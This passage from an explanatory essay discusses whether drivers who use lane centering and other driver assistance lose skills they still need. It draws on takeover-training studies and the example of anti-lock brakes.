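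Experience with a system can outweigh what people hear about it beforehand. In a 2026 experiment in Japan, 55 people who were new to Level 2 automation received minimal instructions, an explanation of what the system could do, or an explanation of its limits. They then supervised the system on a 15-minute highway drive. Trust grew at about the same rate in all three groups, and people whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering. People told what the system could do took over faster than those told about its limits, but not faster than those given minimal instructions. The takeover measure was reaction time, which doesn't show how well a driver steers after taking over.

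Practicing the takeover seems more useful. Wang and colleagues trained 48 people who had been licensed for less than a year to use a Level 3 system, which lets the driver do something else until it signals them to take over. One group learned only how to operate the system. The other two also learned about its limits, distraction and their legal responsibilities, and one of these also practiced taking over. Both groups with the extra lessons looked back at the road and took over sooner. The group that had practiced also steered more smoothly and took fewer long glances away from the road.

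Steering smoothly just after a takeover is a manual skill, and may be the one that daily users of lane centering need most. But these participants had never used driver assistance, so the experiment can't show whether such training prevents the loss of skill.

### Which skills can drivers afford to lose?

Some old driving skills are no longer worth practicing. Before cars had anti-lock brakes, drivers learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, pressing and releasing it so that the wheels kept turning and the car could still steer. Anti-lock brakes do this automatically many times a second, so the driver only has to press hard and keep pressing. Pumping the brakes in a modern car may lengthen the stop, and a driver who never learned to do it has missed little. One could argue that drivers can likewise stop practicing steering and parking once the car does them.

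Drivers can do without a skill only if the system covers every case in which they needed it. Anti-lock brakes come close, since they act whenever the wheels begin to lock and the driver doesn't have to switch them on. Lane centering fails too often to meet this standard. Zhang, Kim and Brennan cite AAA road tests of five Level 2 systems, in which something went wrong about once every 8 miles, such as the car leaving its lane or failing to slow down. Lane keeping was responsible for 73% of these problems. Newer systems may do better, but the driver still has to steer when the lane markings disappear.

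A system that handles nearly every situation could even make the remaining ones harder for the driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that lane centering steers for 99% of the 15,000 km someone drives in a year. The driver steers for the other 150 km, which is little practice, and much of that distance is likely to involve roadworks, heavy rain or worn lane markings. If the system improves to 99.9%, the driver steers for only 15 km, probably the most difficult of all.

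Taken literally, though, the reply is too strict. Anti-lock brakes can fail, and some people drive old cars without them, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone should practice pumping the pedal. Whether a skill is worth keeping also depends on how often the system leaves a case uncovered, whether the driver can see it coming, and what happens if she can't cope. A driver who can't parallel park can usually look for another space, but one who can't hold her lane may have only a second or two before she hits something. Many drivers could therefore do without parking skill, which is probably the skill that assistance erodes most. They still need to be able to steer and read traffic as long as the car may hand control back to them.

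A system that safely replaces a skill may still change how people drive. Anti-lock brakes remove the need to pump the pedal, but Melman and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than taxis without them. Those drivers may have accepted a smaller gap because they had better brakes, which would cancel some of the safety benefit.
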